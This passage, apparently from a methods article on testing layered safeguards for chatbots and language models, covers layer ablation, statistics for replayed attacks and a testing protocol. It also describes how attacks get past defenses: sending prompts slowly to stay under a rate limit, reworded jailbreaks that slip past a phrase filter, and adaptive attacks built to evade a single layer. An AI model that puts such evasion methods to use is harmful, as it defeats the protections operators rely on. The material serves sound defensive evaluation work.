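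The size of the discrepancy depends on how a system routes its traffic. The researchers also simulated a gateway made from public classifiers. Its arbitrator received almost equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, and could release 1,231 of the harmless ones. In this gateway, removing the arbitrator and replacing its verdicts changed similar numbers of decisions, and the arbitrator made 519 more correct decisions than the better of the two constant verdicts. BARBICAN is a single system, and most of its test prompts came from the team's own generator, so its ratio of 674 to 12 isn't typical.

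Few researchers check for the problem. Of the 19 defenses in the study's survey, 16 measure layers by removing or isolating them, and seven send only some of their traffic to later layers. None of their evaluations reports what share of the traffic reaching a later layer is malicious or tries constant verdicts, and only one fully explains what happens to a layer's inputs when the layer is off. The sample came from keyword searches, so it may not represent the whole field.

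An operator planning to remove a layer should delete it in the test and handle its inputs as the live product would without it. An operator deciding whether to buy a better classifier for the same position should try constant verdicts first, since a few hours of testing may show that no classifier could help. In a simple chain such as the invented deployment, where every answer reaches C unless something has already stopped the attack, fixing C's verdict at "safe" has the same effect as skipping C.

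### A rate limit that hid a data leak

Even an experiment with a clearly defined switch can measure the wrong thing if one attack affects the next. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, from June 2026, Alexandre Maiorano tested four simulated chatbots, which were small programs that echoed prompts and had deliberate weaknesses but contained no language model. One had no defenses, one had only a filter for known jailbreak phrases, and one had only usage limits, including a maximum of five requests per second. The fourth had the filter, the usage limits, a login requirement for its tools, and a scrubber that removed passwords and personal data. The table gives the number of vulnerabilities that the automated attacks found.

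| Vulnerability | No defenses | Phrase filter | Usage limits | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks of sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The usage limits appear to prevent data leaks, although no part of them was designed to. The attacks came quickly from one address, and the rate limit cut off each sequence before the step that would have leaked data. It also stopped jailbreaks that happened to follow a burst of other requests. The scrubber, which was meant to stop leaks, was never properly tested because the only chatbot that had it also had the rate limit.

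All ten runs gave identical counts, so repeating the experiment couldn't expose the mistake, but sending the prompts more slowly did. In a separate test with 60 prompts, the chatbot with usage limits blocked nearly all of them when they arrived in a burst. When Maiorano sent them at a rate below the limit, it blocked none, and the fully defended chatbot blocked 10%. An attacker who sent prompts that slowly would have had the same success. The mechanism is easy to see with simulated targets, but the counts don't show how well these defenses would protect a real model.

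### Replaying the same attacks

Once the switches work properly, the main question is how many attacks the test needs. Replaying the same attacks on both configurations can greatly reduce that number. If each configuration faces a fresh set of attacks, chance could easily produce the gap of 10 breaches per 1,000 attacks between FC and SFC. If both face the same attacks, and the system prompt stops 10 of them without making any others succeed, chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

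McNemar's exact test compares two configurations using only the attacks whose outcome changed between them. If the layer had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. Ten changes in the same direction have a two-sided probability of 2 × (½)¹⁰, or 0.002. The thesis on poisoned building rules used the one-sided version. Adding all three layers changed the majority result on 11 questions, always for the better, which gives a probability of (½)¹¹, or 0.0005.

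Language model output is partly random, so some attacks will succeed only with the layer on. If 15 attacks change from breach to block and 5 change the other way, the net difference is still 10, but the two-sided p-value rises to 0.04. When few attacks change outcome, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* favors a variant called mid-p, because the exact test misses real differences considerably more often.

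Medical researchers plan comparisons of two screening tests on the same patients with a formula that also suits replayed attacks. As *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* gives it, the number needed is

n = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²)]² / d²,

where D is the share of cases whose outcome changes and d is the net difference. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. The third column below assumes that every change is a breach prevented, and the last assumes one change in the wrong direction for every three in the right one.

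| Breach rate without and with the layer | Fresh attacks per configuration | Replayed attacks, no reversals | Replayed attacks, some reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 4% | 6,700 | 780 | 1,570 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 1,570 | 3,130 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 15,700 | 31,400 |

Replaying attacks helps, but the effect of a layer is still hard to measure when breaches are rare. Detecting a drop in the breach rate from 0.1% to 0.05% takes ten times as many attacks as detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. Testers can get around this by turning off some of the other layers so that breaches are common, but if the layers overlap, the result may not hold with every layer on.

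### When nothing gets through

A well-defended configuration may have no breaches. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of n failed attacks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, so 500 failed attacks in a row are consistent with any breach rate up to about 0.6%. If 16% of the same attacks succeed without C, C's multiplier is below roughly 0.04, ignoring the uncertainty in the 16%.

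The 3/n rule also helps an operator decide whether to remove a layer. Suppose the operator switches off S and 3,000 attacks all still fail. Removing S then adds at most about one breach per 1,000 attacks of that kind. The operator can conclude that S prevents few of these attacks while F and C are working, but not that S is useless.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should shift the odds between two possible harm rates. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds favoring a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14, but those favoring 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3. Shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean prompts for the first pair of rates, 4,602 for the second, and about 46,000 if the rates are ten times lower again. Clean results are therefore good evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones.

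These figures assume independent attempts, but many test prompts are variations on a few templates. If prompts come in groups of ten and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 530 independent ones. Testers also need to say what they counted. Kaur cites an older Anthropic report in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a harmful answer. The model answered each prompt five times, so a reader can't tell what share of all 1,640 answers were harmful. That share is closer to what users would experience.

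### Attackers who adapt

Replaying the same attacks with a layer on and off shows how the layer changes their outcomes, but not how well it would hold up against an attacker who knows about it and tries to get around it. To measure that, testers have to develop new attacks against each configuration, with the same time and budget for each.

A filter can perform very differently on original and reworded prompts. Maiorano's phrase filter blocked 4 of 20 jailbreak prompts (20%) as originally written, but 5 of 100 (5%) after a language model reworded them without the telltale phrases. The model received no feedback from the filter, and a person who could keep trying would probably do better.

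The source of the saved attacks also affects the result. Attacks that succeeded against the full set of layers have already passed F, so replaying them without F adds no breaches and makes F seem to contribute nothing. Attacks written for the bare model tend to make F look too strong. A fair replay set therefore includes attacks developed against several configurations, with each attack labeled by configuration.

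Kaur argues that an adaptive campaign should count as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last. A single failed campaign can still be strong evidence. If the campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a weak system and 10% against a strong one, its failure multiplies the odds that the system is strong rather than weak by nine. If the success rates were 90% and 85%, the factor would be only 1.5. Testers can estimate the success rate against a weak system by running the same kind of campaign on one they know to be weak, which can often be a configuration with the layer off.

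Campaigns are expensive, so experiments tend to run too few of them to compare configurations precisely. If 9 of 10 campaigns succeeded without a layer and 4 of 10 with it, the difference (p = 0.06) would still fall just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level.

The thesis also tested three adaptive attacks, each designed to evade one layer. With all the layers on, the document filter removed every planted passage, so this run didn't test whether the attacks could evade the other two layers. With only the answer check on, the attack designed to evade it escaped refusal in 17 of 213 attempts, compared with 5 for an ordinary attack. But the attack designed to evade the document filter, which was off, escaped refusal 18 times. Only this comparison showed that the improvement over the ordinary attack can't be credited to the evasion technique.

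### A test protocol

An operator should run these tests on an isolated copy of the system, with no real users and no working connections to outside tools, so that removing a layer puts nobody at risk. The copy needs the same versions, thresholds, time limits and layer order as the product. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out that changing the order of the layers creates a different system.

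For each attempt, testers should log:

- the configuration, including every version and threshold, and what the system does when a layer is off or fails;
- the attack, the request behind it, the number of earlier tries, and the configuration it was developed against;
- each layer's verdict and score, including those of layers that come after the first block;
- the text the user would have received, and any timeout, rate limit or error;
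- the grader's label and version.

To get verdicts from later layers, testers need a recording mode, in which a filter records its decision but lets the attack continue. If F and C only block and never alter what the other layers receive, testers can work out the results of all eight configurations from two passes with both filters recording, one with S and one without. This shortcut fails if a block would have sent the request to another model or changed a later decision. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran every configuration in full because recombining stored results assumes that the rest of the system would have behaved the same way. Testers who take the shortcut should check it against real runs of at least SFC and one configuration with a filter missing.

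If a system needs separate runs, testers should start with the configuration in use (SFC), followed by the three that each lack one layer (FC, SC and SF). These four give the removal effects, which most decisions depend on, and separate the effects of layers that the live product always runs together. The bare model should come next, to confirm that the attacks work. The three single-layer configurations (S, F and C) complete the set of eight and let the analyst estimate interactions. If testers can't run the same number of attacks on every configuration, the heavily defended ones should get the most. In the invented deployment, the allocation that gives the most precise estimates runs about five times as many attacks on SFC as on the bare model.

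Testers should randomize the order of attacks and switch between configurations throughout the test, so that a model update or a temporary slowdown doesn't affect only one configuration. They should use a new session and account for each attempt and send attempts slowly enough to avoid rate limits, unless they are testing those limits. The people or models grading the answers shouldn't know which configuration produced them. With adaptive attacks, testers should also assign human attackers to configurations at random, since a skilled attacker can make any layer look weak.

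Harmless requests should go through every configuration alongside the attacks and be logged the same way. They should include both ordinary requests and ones that only sound dangerous, since filters make most of their mistakes on the second kind. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), for example, sorted each prompt into one of four outcomes: blocked at input, refused by the model, blocked at output, or answered. With the Jev input filter switched on, the filter blocked 24 harmless prompts and the model refused another three, so nearly all the false refusals came from the filter. People should check some of these labels too. In the test without the filter, a keyword search had mislabeled one of the three recorded refusals, which was a helpful answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

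For each configuration, the operator should report false refusals alongside breaches. In He's experiment, the answer check alone cut the attack success rate from 15.7% to 4.6%, but it also cut the share of correct answers on unattacked questions from 90% to 15%. The document filter reduced attack success further, to 2.3%, with no measurable loss of correct answers in the same test.
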